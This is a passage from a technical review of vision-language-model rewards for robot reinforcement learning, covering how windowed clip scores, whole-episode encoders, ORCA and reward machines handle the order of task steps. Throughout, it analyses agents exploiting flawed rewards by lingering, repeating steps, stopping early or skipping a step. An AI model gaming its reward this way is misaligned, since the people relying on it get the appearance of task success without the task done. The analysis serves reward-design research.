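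Physics largely imposes the order of steps in all six tasks in the experiments, which include opening a drawer, closing a window and moving a puck. Agents trained with the image-based reward did better overall than those trained with the simulator's default reward, although errors in recognising motions sometimes made them do much worse than agents trained with the simulator-based version. These results show that rising rewards can speed up learning, but they cannot show that such rewards enforce an order.

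The two buttons have no such physical order. The table gives the totals for four possible episodes, again without the seam windows. The index reward is 0.5 for each window of a red press and 1 for each window of a green press.

| Episode | Clip scores 0.30 and 0.25, no discount | Same scores, γ = 0.99 | Index reward, no discount | Index reward, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green (correct) | 46.8 | 22.5 | 127.5 | 49.7 |
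| Green, red | 46.8 | 20.7 | 127.5 | 68.0 |
| Red, red | 51.0 | 23.5 | 85.0 | 39.2 |
| Green, green | 42.5 | 19.6 | 170.0 | 78.5 |

The correct episode never has the highest total. Combining the index reward with a discount makes the problem worse, because the last step has the largest reward and the discounted total is highest when that step is done first.

### Lingering and repeating

The table also shows that an agent can gain by ignoring the instruction and doing the highest-reward step twice. It can also gain within a step by replacing average windows with the best-scoring one. Suppose the clip scores in the two-button example range from 0.225 to 0.275 and average 0.25. Each replacement adds 0.025, so 30 replacements offset the seam bound of 0.75, which is the most that the right order could be worth. Sustaining the best score for the whole episode would add 4.6, about six times that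 bound. This gain increases with the length of the episode, whereas the seam bound stays the same.

If the highest-scoring clip shows something still, such as a gripper hovering over a button, the agent can stop there. If it shows a movement, the agent has to repeat the movement. The softmax correction strengthens this incentive. Suppose windows that show a press score 0.48 and all others score 0. An agent whose presses fill a third of the 185 windows earns about 30, while one that presses the same button throughout earns about 89.

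An agent would have a reason to move on if later stages of a task reliably scored higher than earlier ones. Ding, Luo and colleagues point out in *CLIP4MC* that clips from different stages can match the instruction about equally well. If the first step scores as high as the last, the agent gains no extra reward by finishing. They also examined MineCLIP's rewards during milking and shearing episodes. When an agent could get a higher reward far from the animal, it tended to stay there instead of approaching.

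In the later version of this work, Jiang and colleagues trained the model to give higher scores when the target looks larger, since an agent usually has to get close to an object before using it. The correlation between the target's size and the reward rose from 0.62 with the original MineCLIP to 0.81, and success at hunting a cow rose from 11.6% to 39.8%. With the original model, an agent hunting a chicken kept looking at the sky and never succeeded. Apparent size is a useful sign of progress towards an animal, but it doesn't indicate which of two equally close buttons the robot has already pressed.

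More capable models do not necessarily remove the problem. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using a vision-language model to detect success from video. The model often detected success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut. The agent's reward rose over training, but it never completed the task. The cause was false detections of success rather than a sum over windows, but the agent exploited the reward in a similar way.

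The incentive to linger is even stronger if success ends the episode, because finishing then cuts off all later rewards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this in RoboLongR, which rewards the agent with a progress score between 0 and 1 at every frame and gives no bonus at the end. Suppose an agent has a progress score of 0.9 at frame 200 of a possible 500. If it finishes, it receives at most 1 more. If it holds its position for the remaining 300 frames with γ = 0.99, it receives a discounted total of about 86. RoboLongR lowers the scores of failures that repeatedly receive high progress scores, which reduces but does not remove the incentive. The agents nevertheless succeeded 31.8% of the time on average, compared with 7.8% before this training, so an incentive to linger does not always prevent learning.

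A large bonus for success, like the one Jiang and colleagues used, can outweigh the reward from lingering. The bonus requires a reliable test of success, and it enforces step order only if that test checks the order. *MineDojo* includes a variant that rewards changes in probability, so an agent gets no reward for waiting. But the variant's undiscounted total is the last probability minus the first, which contains even less information about the order of the steps. The variant also did badly on animal tasks, with 7.6% success at milking a cow, against 64.5% with the usual reward.

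### Rewards without memory

These problems are special cases of a known limit on what rewards can express. A reward is called Markov if it depends only on the current state of the environment, the action and possibly the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of episodes. For each, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

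Their central example has two states, visited one after the other, with the same two actions available in each. The agent should take one action in the first state and the other in the second. Actions 1 and 2 earn p and q in the first state, and u and v in the second. The two acceptable episodes earn p + γv and q + γu, and the two unacceptable episodes earn p + γu and q + γv. Each pair adds up to p + q + γ(u + v), so the acceptable episodes cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones.

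Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, and in nearly all the settings they tried, Markov rewards could express only some of those sets. A more natural example of a task they cannot express is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Any direction is fine, but the right move now depends on the earlier moves.

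A similar argument applies to the buttons if the robot rests between presses and a press leaves no trace. Let r and g be the rewards for a red and a green press, and d the discount factor applied to the second press. The correct episode, red-then-green, earns r + dg. It beats green-then-red, which earns g + dr, only if r is greater than g. Without a discount, the two always tie. It beats two red presses, which earn r + dr, only if g is greater than r. Both conditions cannot hold, so no choice of r and g makes red-then-green the best of the four episodes in the table.

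The limit depends on what counts as the state. As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes, Abel and colleagues define tasks and rewards over a state that contains enough information to predict how the environment will change. The current picture of the buttons is enough to predict what a press will do, because a press has the same effect whatever came before, but it is not enough to judge the order of the presses.

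Adding memory to the state removes the contradiction. The designer can add a single bit that switches on at the first red press, and give a reward of 1 for the first green press after that. To enforce the strict reading, the designer can add a second bit that records an early green press, and withhold the reward if that bit is on. The reward then depends on the past only through these bits, so it is Markov in the enlarged state. *Reward Machines* (2020) develops this idea for longer sequences of events. A reward could also depend on the complete history, but Abel and colleagues doubt that an agent could learn well from such a reward, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length, a problem that using only two bits avoids.

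The agent needs the memory too. A robot at rest receives the same picture before the first press and between the two presses. If its policy depends only on that picture, it cannot choose red the first time and green the second, even with a perfect reward. *RM-VLM* (2026) therefore gives the policy the memory state along with the observation.

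## Longer windows and whole-episode similarity scores

A clip score can reflect the order of two steps only if one window shows both, so an obvious fix is to lengthen the window. If the window covers the whole episode, the summed reward becomes a single similarity score, and the seam bound rules out very little. But a longer window recovers the order only if the encoder receives frames that show the steps and responds to their order. Using more frames can solve missed steps. The encoder's weak response to order is harder to fix, and it persists in a large embedding model tested in November 2026.

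### What changes as the window grows

Suppose the gripper in the two-button episode touches the red button during frames 46 to 55 and the green button during frames 146 to 155. The table shows what happens as the window grows from 16 frames to all 200. The last column assumes an encoder that reads 8 frames regardless of window length.

| Window length | Windows in the episode | Windows across the seam | Windows showing both contacts in full | Spacing of the 8 frames |
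|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 185 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 50 | 151 | 49 | 0 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 101 | 99 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 128 | 73 | 73 | 19 | 16 |
| 150 | 51 | 51 | 41 | 18.75 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25 |

With the same illustrative scores (average 0.25, range 0.05), the seam bound for 100-frame windows is 99 × 0.05, or about 5. That is 20% of the total of about 25, compared with 1.6% for 16-frame windows. But a window must be at least 110 frames long, more than half the episode, to show both contacts. Shorter windows can at most show the arm leaving one button and approaching the other, and if the robot pauses for longer between presses, they don't show even that. Only a window that covers the whole episode is sure to include both presses however long the pause is.

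A looser bound allows a large difference in reward between the right order and a wrong one, but that difference could just as well favour the wrong order.

### Steps that fall between frames

Most video encoders read a fixed number of frames, so a longer window spaces them further apart. If an encoder reads n evenly spaced frames from a stretch of L frames, it reads one every L/n frames. A step that lasts d frames is certain to include one of them only if

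d ≥ L/n

If the step is shorter and the sampling starts at a random point, the chance of catching it is dn/L.

Sampling 8 frames from the 200-frame two-button episode places them 200/8 = 25 frames apart. Each arm movement lasts 70 frames, so at least two of the 8 frames show it. Each button contact lasts only 10 frames, so the chance that any of the 8 frames shows it is 10/25 = 40%. If sampling starts at frame 1, it includes frames 51 and 151, which show the two contacts. If it starts at frame 13, it skips from frame 38 to 63 and from 138 to 163, and misses both. The encoder then receives pictures of an arm near each button, which look the same whether the arm pressed the buttons or only hovered over them.

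Catching every 10-frame contact requires sampling 200/10 = 20 frames from this episode, and 100 from a ten-step episode of 1,000 frames. Missed frames are more serious under the strict reading of an instruction, which also forbids pressing green early. If the robot taps green, then presses red and then green, and the first tap falls between two sampled frames, the sampled frames look like a correct episode.

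Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Caved or Convinced*, use the same quantity, dn/L, which they call the coverage ratio, to study questions about which of two events came first. They tested nine open video language models, which answer in words instead of returning a similarity. Each test video has two actions, lasting 1.8 to 4.5 seconds, inserted into a longer background video, and each has a twin with the two actions swapped. In the main tests the models received 16 frames, one every 5 to 11 seconds, and the coverage ratio was always below 0.7. By shifting where the sampling started, they could make the same number of frames catch both actions or miss both.

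If the frames miss both actions, a video and its twin give the model identical pictures, so no model can do better than chance. When the frames caught both actions, five of the nine models gave the right order 73% to 83% of the time, and the other four stayed at 50% to 52%. Replacing the frames of the two actions with background reduced those five models to chance, but replacing the same number of background frames did not. Telling the models the time of each frame sometimes helped when the actions were visible, but never when the frames missed them.

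More frames do not always help, even when they include the actions. Cao and colleagues lengthened the videos while keeping the spacing between frames constant, so the two actions made up a smaller share of the frames. LLaVA-OneVision fell from about 75% correct with 16 frames to barely above chance with 24, while two other models remained well above chance even with 64.

They also propose a check that does not require knowing whether the frames caught the actions. The program asks the model about the frames in their real order and again in reverse. If the answer does not flip, the program treats the frames as inconclusive and either takes more frames or gives no answer. With this check, the five models that could read order were right on 92% to 100% of the videos they answered. But they answered only 47% to 85% of the videos, and a reward that used this check would be unable to score order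 in the remaining episodes.

### Averaging the frames removes the order

The simplest way to turn several frames into one vector is to average their separate vectors. If f(x_i) is the vector of frame i, the vector of the episode is

v = [f(x_1) + f(x_2) + … + f(x_n)] / n

Because v is computed from a sum over the frames, their order doesn't affect it. In the two-button example, four of the 8 frames come from each half of the episode, at matching points. Swapping the presses therefore gives the same 8 frames in a different order, and exactly the same v.

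The similarity with the instruction's vector t shows what has happened:

cos(v, t) = [f(x_1) · t + f(x_2) · t + … + f(x_n) · t] / (n ‖v‖ ‖t‖)

The numerator adds up one score per frame, so the result is a summed reward with a single-frame window, apart from a rescaling that also does not depend on order. Although the score covers the whole episode, averaging makes it ignore frame order entirely, even the order within short windows that a sliding-window sum could capture.

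An encoder that accounts for each frame's position can avoid this. Whether it gives noticeably different vectors to different orders depends on its training and can only be determined by testing.

### Early tests of video encoders

Bagad, Tapaswi and Snoek (2023), in *Test of Time*, tested seven video-language models on 180 pairs of synthetic videos and sentences such as "a red circle appears before a yellow circle". For each video, a model had to give a higher score to the right sentence than to one with the two events swapped. The models' accuracy was between 46% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. Six of the seven reached at least 87% when the video and the sentence contained only one event, so the artificial look of the videos does not explain the low accuracy on order.

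A reward requires the opposite comparison, between different episodes under the same instruction. Bagad and colleagues also tested this by giving each model one sentence and two videos, and the results were no better, at 42% to 52%.

*ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) extended the question to realistic tasks, to find out whether such models could supervise reinforcement learning. The dataset has over 4,000 videos from a simulated home, Minecraft and the real world, each showing one to eight actions. Its permutation problems test order directly. Each problem has three videos of the same actions in different orders (two if there are only two actions), and the model must match each video to its description. In one video, for example, someone puts a fork in a sink, turns the water on and picks the fork up again. In another, the person picks the fork up first, puts it back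 and then turns the water on.

They tested three models. For CLIP, they averaged the vectors of 32 evenly spaced frames, so the order of the frames could not affect the score. ViCLIP, a video encoder, read 8 frames and returned a cosine similarity. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, received 16 frames, described them, wrote a summary and scored how well the summary fitted each description.

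On the permutation problems, CLIP and ViCLIP did barely better than a baseline that always gives the most common answer. GPT-4o did clearly better on short sequences, but its score fell after four actions and was about half its initial level at eight. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer general models are much more capable.

Sparse frame sampling probably contributed to GPT-4o's decline, since 16 frames leave only two per action in a sequence of eight actions. It cannot explain ViCLIP's result on the shortest sequences, where two actions share 8 frames. The encoder must have received frames from both actions in those sequences and made little use of their order.

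CLIP could have gained its small lead over the baseline without responding to order, because different orders can leave visible differences in the pictures themselves, such as a fork lying in the sink while the water runs.

Wybitul and colleagues also included general problems with several steps, in which the videos differ in their actions as well as their order. CLIP did much better on these, and its performance held up as the number of actions rose from two to eight. A reward model can therefore do well on long tasks without being able to detect order, so a test of that ability has to keep the actions the same and change only their sequence.

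### Training an encoder to respond to order

Encoders learn by matching videos with captions. Most mismatched pairs in their training differ in objects or scenery, so encoders seldom need the order of events to tell a right caption from a wrong one. Bagad and colleagues tried to change this in VideoCLIP, one of the seven models they had tested. They joined two captioned clips from the same video and linked the captions with "before" or "after". They also added wrong answers in which the events were swapped. Training took one to three hours on four graphics cards.

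The model's accuracy at choosing the right sentence rose from 49.6% to 85.7% on videos from the ActivityNet dataset and from 48.1% to 66.5% on another dataset, TEMPO. The two clips were on average about 59 seconds apart in ActivityNet and 6 seconds apart in TEMPO, and Bagad and colleagues found that order is harder to learn when events are close together. Distant events often have different objects and backgrounds, which gives the model more information. A robot pressing two buttons on the same table within seconds resembles the harder case.

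The ability also transferred unevenly. The model trained on ActivityNet scored only 52.5% on the coloured circles, while a version trained on first-person videos of household activities scored 85.6%. An engineer therefore could not assume that an encoder that scores well on one kind of video would respond to order in robot footage.

Kim, Piergiovanni and colleagues (2025), in *VideoComp*, built training data from longer videos with several events, mostly of everyday activities and cooking. A language model rewrote the captions with the events in the wrong order, and the training used a penalty that, for a single wrong caption, amounts to

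max(sim(V, T′) − sim(V, T), 0)

where V is the video, T the correct caption, T′ the reordered one and sim their cosine similarity. The penalty falls to zero as soon as the correct caption scores even slightly higher. That is enough for choosing between two captions. A reward needs more, because the difference has to exceed the ordinary variation between episodes, and this penalty does nothing to widen it. It also compares two captions for one video instead of two videos for one instruction.

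Another approach is to play videos backwards. *Reversed in Time* (2024) includes a benchmark of clips and their reversed copies, and found that training on the reversed copies as wrong answers improves a model's grasp of time. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh, 2026) used this benchmark to test Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, an encoder built from a large vision-language model. Given a description, the encoder ranked the right clip first 89.5% of the time, but this fell to 55.5% when the reversed copies were added to the collection.

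The reason is that the encoder gives a clip and its reversed copy almost the same vector, with an average cosine similarity of 0.951. Descriptions of the two directions, such as pushing a cup and pulling it, lie much further apart. If v and v′ are the vectors of the two clips, and t and t′ those of their descriptions, then the average advantage of the right clip over the wrong one is

½ (t − t′) · (v − v′)

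Oyama and colleagues report an average length of 0.67 for t − t′ and 0.29 for v − v′, and an average cosine of 0.09 between them. Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate of the advantage, about 0.02. This is smaller than the 0.05 by which clip scores in the two-button example vary for reasons unrelated to order.

Their own training method pushes the vectors of each clip and its reversed copy apart, in the direction that separates the two descriptions. By the same estimate, this raises the advantage to about 0.03. The right clip ranked first for 63.2% of descriptions, up from 55.5% but still far below the 89.5% without reversed copies.

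Reversing a video also differs from reordering its steps. A reversed push looks like a pull, so an encoder can detect the change from a few neighbouring frames, but swapping two button presses leaves each press unchanged. Oyama and colleagues therefore included a test called Vinoground, which has 500 pairs of clips whose captions use the same words but describe the events in the opposite order. For a reward, the most relevant result is how often both captions score higher with their own clip than with the other clip. This happened in 8.2% of pairs before training and 10.9% after, compared with 25% for random guessing.

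An encoder can score below chance here because it often ranks the same clip higher for both captions, which counts as a failure. If these scores were used as rewards, about nine pairs in ten would have at least one instruction for which the clip with the right order gets no more reward than the other clip.

In the same experiments, training for order without any safeguard lowered the encoder's accuracy on ordinary descriptions from 58.4% to 54.7%, or to 50.1% if the training changed all the weights of its language model. An earlier method, TARA, lowered it to 44.8%. A reward based on such an encoder would be worse at recognising the steps themselves. Oyama and colleagues kept accuracy at 58.4% by penalising changes to the encoder's original vectors.

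The network loses some information about time before its final layer. A simple classifier could tell forward clips from reversed ones 82% of the time using vectors from a middle layer, but only 66% using those from the final layer. A similarity reward uses the final vector, so it misses the information lost between those layers.

### One score at the end of the episode

Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, put the whole-episode window into practice. The agent receives nothing until the last frame, T, and then a single score:

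r_t = 0 for t < T

r_T = z_d · z_v

Here z_v is the vector of the episode's video and z_d is the vector of the task description, which can be a sentence or a video of someone doing the task. The encoder, S3D, was trained on short clips of people carrying out everyday activities. It takes 32 frames as input, so the program keeps every fourth frame of each 128-frame episode. Any step that lasts at least four frames is then sure to appear in the input. In a ten-step episode of 1,000 frames, the same encoder would receive about one frame in 31.

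This design removes the incentive to linger and collect the same score repeatedly, because the robot is rewarded only once. It also makes the reward sensitive to how the robot moves. When the description was a video, the trained robot tended to copy its style, such as a wide swing of the arm or a twist of the wrist. Sontakke and colleagues also tried scoring only the last image of the episode with CLIP, and the agents did very poorly, which suggests that the video encoder uses information about movement that a final image lacks.

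None of this shows that the reward can enforce step order, because the tasks with written descriptions (closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button) were each a single step. Robots that learned from these descriptions earned more than twice the task reward of two competing methods before any further training. On harder tasks, such as opening a tap, the robot sometimes approached the object without finishing, and needed an additional demonstration. VideoCLIP, which uses features from the same type of encoder as S3D, was close to chance in the test with coloured circles, so there is little reason to expect S3D to distinguish two orders of the same steps.

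The single score also doesn't indicate which step came too early. If an episode with the wrong order earns less, the agent has to work out why over many attempts.

### Windows that grow from the first frame

A window that starts at the beginning of the episode and grows by one frame at a time includes the earlier steps while still giving a score at each moment. Unlike a sliding window, it can score the green press differently depending on whether a red press came before it. *SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such windows to measure a robot's progress. The first covers about ten frames and the last nearly the whole video. V-JEPA 2, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of videos, turns each window into a vector.

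For a successful episode, the program measures the distance from each window's vector to the vector of the complete video, rather than to that of a sentence, and converts smaller distances into higher progress scores. On 700 successful episodes, chosen because they advanced steadily, the scores rose from one moment to the next about 99% of the time.

But we can learn little about order from this result, because each video serves as its own reference. As the window grows, it contains more of the video, so its vector should approach the full video's vector regardless of which step came first. A green-then-red episode compared with itself could produce an equally smooth curve. To detect the wrong order, the program would have to compare the episode with videos in the right order, using an encoder that places the two orders far apart.

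Growing windows also lose detail over time. An encoder that reads 8 frames samples one every 5 frames when the window is 40 frames long, and one every 25 when it reaches 200. Fewer of the sampled frames therefore show an early step by the time that step matters for scoring a later one. Each new frame is also a smaller part of the window than the last, so a brief action late in the episode may barely change the vector. A 200-frame episode also requires about 190 passes through the encoder instead of one.

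For training in simulation, Fei and colleagues use only the vector of the whole episode. A successful attempt gets a reward of 1, and a failed one gets less, depending on how close its vector is to those of successful attempts from the same round of training. This raised the success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, from 48.9% to 99.2%. With real robots, they instead reward each moment by the change in progress since the previous one. These changes show when the robot advanced, but they add up to the last progress value minus the first, so the total again depends on how the encoder represents the whole episode.

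The method also groups successful attempts by similarity and compares each failure with the nearest group. Fei and colleagues do this because a robot can often complete a task in several ways, such as placing object A before object B or B before A. Their method is therefore meant to accept either order whenever the simulator counts both as successes. An engineer who wants only one order would need a success test that rejects the other. Even then, a wrong-order episode whose vector lies close to the successful ones could earn almost 0.8, the most a failed attempt can receive in their best-performing version.

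## Detecting steps first and checking their order second

Tests by Bagad and colleagues showed that video encoders recognise single events much better than they tell which of two events came first. An engineer can work around this weakness by using the model only to identify which step a clip shows. A small program, the ordered aggregator, then records which steps have happened and gives credit for a step only if it was due.

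For the two buttons, the model scores each window once against "pressing the red button" and once against "pressing the green button", instead of scoring it against the whole instruction. A high green score produces a large reward only if a high red score came earlier. The two orders still contain the same windows, but the aggregator also uses their positions, so the rest-pose result no longer applies.

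### Three ways of matching a demonstration that go wrong

A video of someone doing the task can serve as the list of steps. In *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat each frame of a demonstration as a subgoal, a situation the agent has to reproduce. They first examine three existing ways to compare an agent's episode with a demonstration, and build a small grid world in which each one fails.

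Optimal transport matches the agent's frames to the demonstration's frames to minimize the total distance between matched frames. Every frame has the same weight, but an early frame can be matched to a late one. In the counterexample, an agent that moves clockwise around the grid, as in the demonstration, earns the same reward as one that moves anticlockwise and visits the subgoals in reverse.

Dynamic time warping, an older technique for aligning recordings that run at different speeds, rules this out. It pairs the agent's first frame with the demonstration's first frame and the agent's last with the demonstration's last, and it never moves backwards through the demonstration. But it lets any number of the agent's frames match the same subgoal. Suppose the demonstration shows A, B and C, and an agent with 100 frames starts at A, reaches B at frame 2 and stays there. Frames 1 to 99 all match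 perfectly, so the agent loses reward only for frame 100, which has to match C. An agent that continues to C loses some reward for every frame on the way that matches neither B nor C. In the grid world, stalling at the second subgoal earns as much reward as finishing.

A third method, TemporalOT, uses optimal transport but pairs only frames from about the same point in each video. This works if the agent and the demonstration move at the same pace. In the counterexample, the demonstration jumps several squares at a time, while the agent can move only one. An agent that lingers at the early subgoals and runs out of time gets a higher reward than an agent that finishes, because its pace fits the pairing better.

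### Ordered coverage

Huey and colleagues replace these methods with ORCA, short for "ordered coverage alignment". It keeps a table of values C(t, j), which measure how well the agent has covered the first j subgoals, in order, by frame t. Another number, P(t, j), measures how closely frame t matches subgoal j, from near 0 for a poor match to 1 for a perfect one. It equals e to the power of −λd, where d is the distance between the two pictures' vectors and λ is a constant. For the first subgoal, C is simply the best match so far. The program fills in the rest of the table with the rule

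C(t, j) = max( C(t−1, j), C(t, j−1) P(t, j) )

The first term keeps any credit the agent has already earned. The second term multiplies the credit for the earlier subgoals by the match with the current one, so even a perfect match gives little credit if an earlier subgoal is missing.

The rule works the same way if P comes from a video-language model that scores clips against named steps. Suppose each button press fills one window, and the model gives 0.9 to the button the robot is pressing and 0.1 to the other.

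| | Red, then green | Green, then red |
|---|---|---|
| P for red in windows 1 and 2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| P for green in windows 1 and 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Sum of all four scores | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C(1, red) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C(1, green) | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| C(2, red) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C(2, green) | max(0.09, 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.81 | max(0.09, 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09 |

The plain sums are equal, but the right order has nine times the coverage of the wrong one. This ratio does not shrink as tasks get longer. With ten steps and the same detection values, the right order has a coverage of 0.9^10, or 0.35, and swapping two neighbouring steps lowers it to 0.039.

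C never falls, so an agent could touch the last subgoal once, move away and keep its credit. Huey and colleagues therefore set the reward at frame t to

r_t = C(t, n−1) P(t, n)

where n is the number of subgoals. The agent has to cover everything before the last subgoal and then keep matching the last one.

In the full two-button episode, each press has 85 windows of its own. If they all have the detection values above, and we again leave out the windows across the seam, red-then-green earns 0.09 in each red window and 0.81 in each green window, for a total of 76.5. Green-then-red, red twice and green twice each earn 15.3. The correct episode now earns more than the other three, which no fixed reward per press could achieve. The agent can still gain by lingering, but only on the green button after pressing red.

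ORCA enforces only the loose reading of "in order". If the robot presses green, then red, then green again, the last press still reaches the full 0.81 because the rule doesn't penalise the early press. Likewise, an agent that cuts a cable, tests it and cuts again would end with as much coverage as one that tested first.

### What the ORCA experiments measured

Huey and colleagues tested ORCA on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. They kept the first fifth of each demonstration at its original speed and made the rest five to ten times faster. A score of 1 means the agent accumulated as much success over an episode as the expert did. ORCA averaged 0.50, compared with 0.11 for TemporalOT, 0.04 for optimal transport and 0.01 for dynamic time warping. The researchers also trained a simulated humanoid to move its arms into four poses. With ORCA, it met the success test for an average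 of 43.3 of the 120 moments in an episode, compared with 6.55 with TemporalOT.

A simpler ordered aggregator moved on to the next subgoal once the match with the current one passed a fixed threshold. It did much worse, averaging 0.16 on Meta-World, so tracking the order was not enough. ORCA's partial credit may have helped because it gives an agent some reward before any match passes a threshold.

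But partial credit can also lead an agent to skip a step. In one task, the robot has to grasp a stick and use it to push a bottle. An agent trained only on ORCA pushed the bottle without the stick. Its arm started close to the stick, so its frames already matched the grasping subgoals fairly well, and the high credit for pushing made up for the imperfect match.

To avoid such shortcuts, Huey and colleagues spent the first half of training on TemporalOT, which teaches the agent to give each subgoal equal time. On the stick task, this raised the score from 0.46 to 1.25. (An agent that finishes sooner than the expert can score above 1.) The benefit depended on how well TemporalOT worked alone. When the demonstrations ran at normal speed, pretraining raised the Meta-World average from 0.33 to 0.57. With the sped-up demonstrations, it made almost no difference (0.50 against 0.49). For the humanoid,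 which learned little from TemporalOT, pretraining lowered the result from 62.9 to 43.3.

These experiments mainly show that ORCA can learn from badly timed demonstrations. Few of the tasks test step order, because objects constrain the sequence in many of the robot tasks and the humanoid only had to hold a final pose. The argument that ORCA enforces order rests on its recursion and on a proof by Huey and colleagues. They compare two episodes that differ only in whether the agent covered the preceding subgoal before reaching the current one, and show that the episode that covered it earns more reward at that moment.

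### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite-state automaton that stores progress as a single current state instead of a row of numbers. It has a fixed set of states and a rule that selects the next state from the current one and the latest events, and each transition can carry a reward. In an example from *Reward Machines*, an agent has to bring coffee to an office. The machine stays in its first state until the agent has the coffee, then in its second until the agent reaches the office, when it gives a reward of 1. If the agent steps on a decoration in either state, the episode ends without a reward.

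A separate program, the labelling function, reports which events are happening. In the office it checks the agent's position on a grid. For video, it could be a clip model that reports a press whenever the score passes a threshold.

The machine for the two buttons needs four states: Start, Red done, Finished and Failed. The last two end the episode.

| Current state | Red press detected | Green press detected | Neither |
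|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Go to Red done, reward 0 | Go to Failed, reward 0 | Stay |
| Red done | Stay | Go to Finished, reward 1 | Stay |

Pressing red then green earns 1, while green then red, red twice, and green twice all earn 0. The agent receives the reward only once, so it gains nothing by waiting or repeating a step. This machine follows the strict reading. For the loose reading, the engineer changes one entry so that pressing green in Start keeps the machine in Start.

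The agent also receives the machine's state. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) writes the policy as π(a | s, u), the probability of action a given environment state s and machine state u. The agent can then learn to reach for red in Start and for green in Red done, even though the camera image is the same in both.

An agent can also learn from episodes in which it does the steps in the wrong order. Suppose it presses green first and fails. The table shows that the same movement would have earned 1 in the state Red done, so the program adds this imagined experience to the training data. By the time the agent first manages to press red, it has already learned how to press green. *Reward Machines* proves that this method still converges to the best policy for small problems where the agent keeps a separate value for every combination of state and action.

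A machine can handle any rule that a regular expression can describe, including loops and fixed numbers of repetitions, but it cannot keep an unlimited count. Tracking progress through the instruction to press blue once, purple twice and pink three times takes seven states. But sliding windows complicate counting. A 10-frame button contact fits entirely inside seven different 16-frame windows, so a machine that counts every detection could count one press as seven. To prevent this, the engineer has to require the score to fall before another press can count.

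### Instructions that fix only part of the order

Many instructions let some steps happen in any order, such as "press red and blue in either order, then green". The machine then needs a separate state for each set of completed steps: none, red only, blue only, red and blue, and all three. *Reward Machines* describes such a machine for fetching coffee and mail before going to the office. The agent can learn to fetch whichever is closer first.

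The number of states grows quickly when steps have no fixed order. Six steps that can be done in any order have 2^6, or 64, possible sets of completed steps. A partial order reduces that number. In one task from *RM-VLM*, an agent has to visit six objects, two of each colour, with both red ones before the blue ones and both blue ones before the green ones. Only 10 sets of completed visits can occur if the agent follows this order, and 8 of the 720 possible sequences are correct.

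A reward machine can also be too strict if its designer picks one acceptable order and forbids the rest. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (2024) avoids this by building the machine from every partially ordered plan that reaches the goal. An agent can still learn any policy that a machine built from just one of those plans would allow. ORCA allows only one order because its single demonstration shows the steps in that order. If the person in the video happens to lay the fork before the knife, ORCA requires that order.

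### How well the two-level design works

*RM-VLM* provides the clearest test of the two-level design, in which a vision-language model decides which events hold in each picture and a reward machine tracks their order. The agents learned from recorded episodes in an 8 × 8 grid world where objects look the same after being visited. On a task that required going to a red triangle, then a green one, then a blue one, the agents succeeded every time. The success rate fell to 31% when the same vision-language model instead estimated progress on the full instruction, and to 14% when it judged whether the task was complete. On a task with six objects, the two-level design succeeded 98% of the time, and both alternatives never succeeded. The agents in both comparisons had policies with memory, so a lack of memory does not explain the difference.

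A smaller experiment measured how much the reward depends on memory. The vision-language model received the frames of correct episodes in shuffled order and estimated each frame's progress on the task "reach a triangle, then a circle". Its estimates had a correlation of 0.54 with the true sequence. The correlation rose to 0.88 when visited objects turned yellow, which gave the model a visible trace of the earlier step. It reached 0.99 when the program used detections to split the episode at the triangle and the model scored each part separately.

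The design works less well when individual steps are hard to detect. In a simulated robot scene, the agent had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both. It succeeded 53% of the time with the model's labels and 97% with perfect ones, because the model did not reliably recognise a closed drawer or window. In a 3D world where the agent had to collect three boxes in order, it succeeded 74% of the time with the model's labels and 75% with perfect ones, so detection errors caused almost none of the failures.

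### Trained models that track progress

A trained network can also detect steps and check their order at the same time, and output how far a task has advanced. These models differ in what information they keep about earlier steps.

Hung, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *VICtoR*, use a language model, GPT-4, to divide a task into stages and list the state that each object should be in at each stage. For "move the block into the closed drawer", the drawer is closed in the first stage and open in the second. A detector finds each object in the current image and classifies its state. If every state fits a stage, the program takes that as the current stage, and if no stage fits, it assumes the first. Another network estimates which motion the robot is making and how far it has got. The reward is the change in the total

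λ × (number of motions already completed) + progress within the current motion

where λ is a constant that makes the total rise from one motion to the next. On tasks with more than four motions, VICtoR improved the success rate by 43% over the best earlier method.

VICtoR needs each completed step to leave a visible change, because it determines the stage from the current image and keeps no information from earlier images. The buttons in the running example spring back, so the scene matches the same stage whichever button the robot has pressed.

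Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, read the stage from a window of frames and then estimate the progress within it. They trained the model on videos of people using robot arms to fold T-shirts. Earlier methods had labelled frames by elapsed time, so a fully flattened shirt could have a progress value anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening took. Chen and colleagues instead asked annotators to mark where each subtask began and ended, and set

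progress = (average share of the earlier subtasks) + (average share of this one) × (fraction of it completed)

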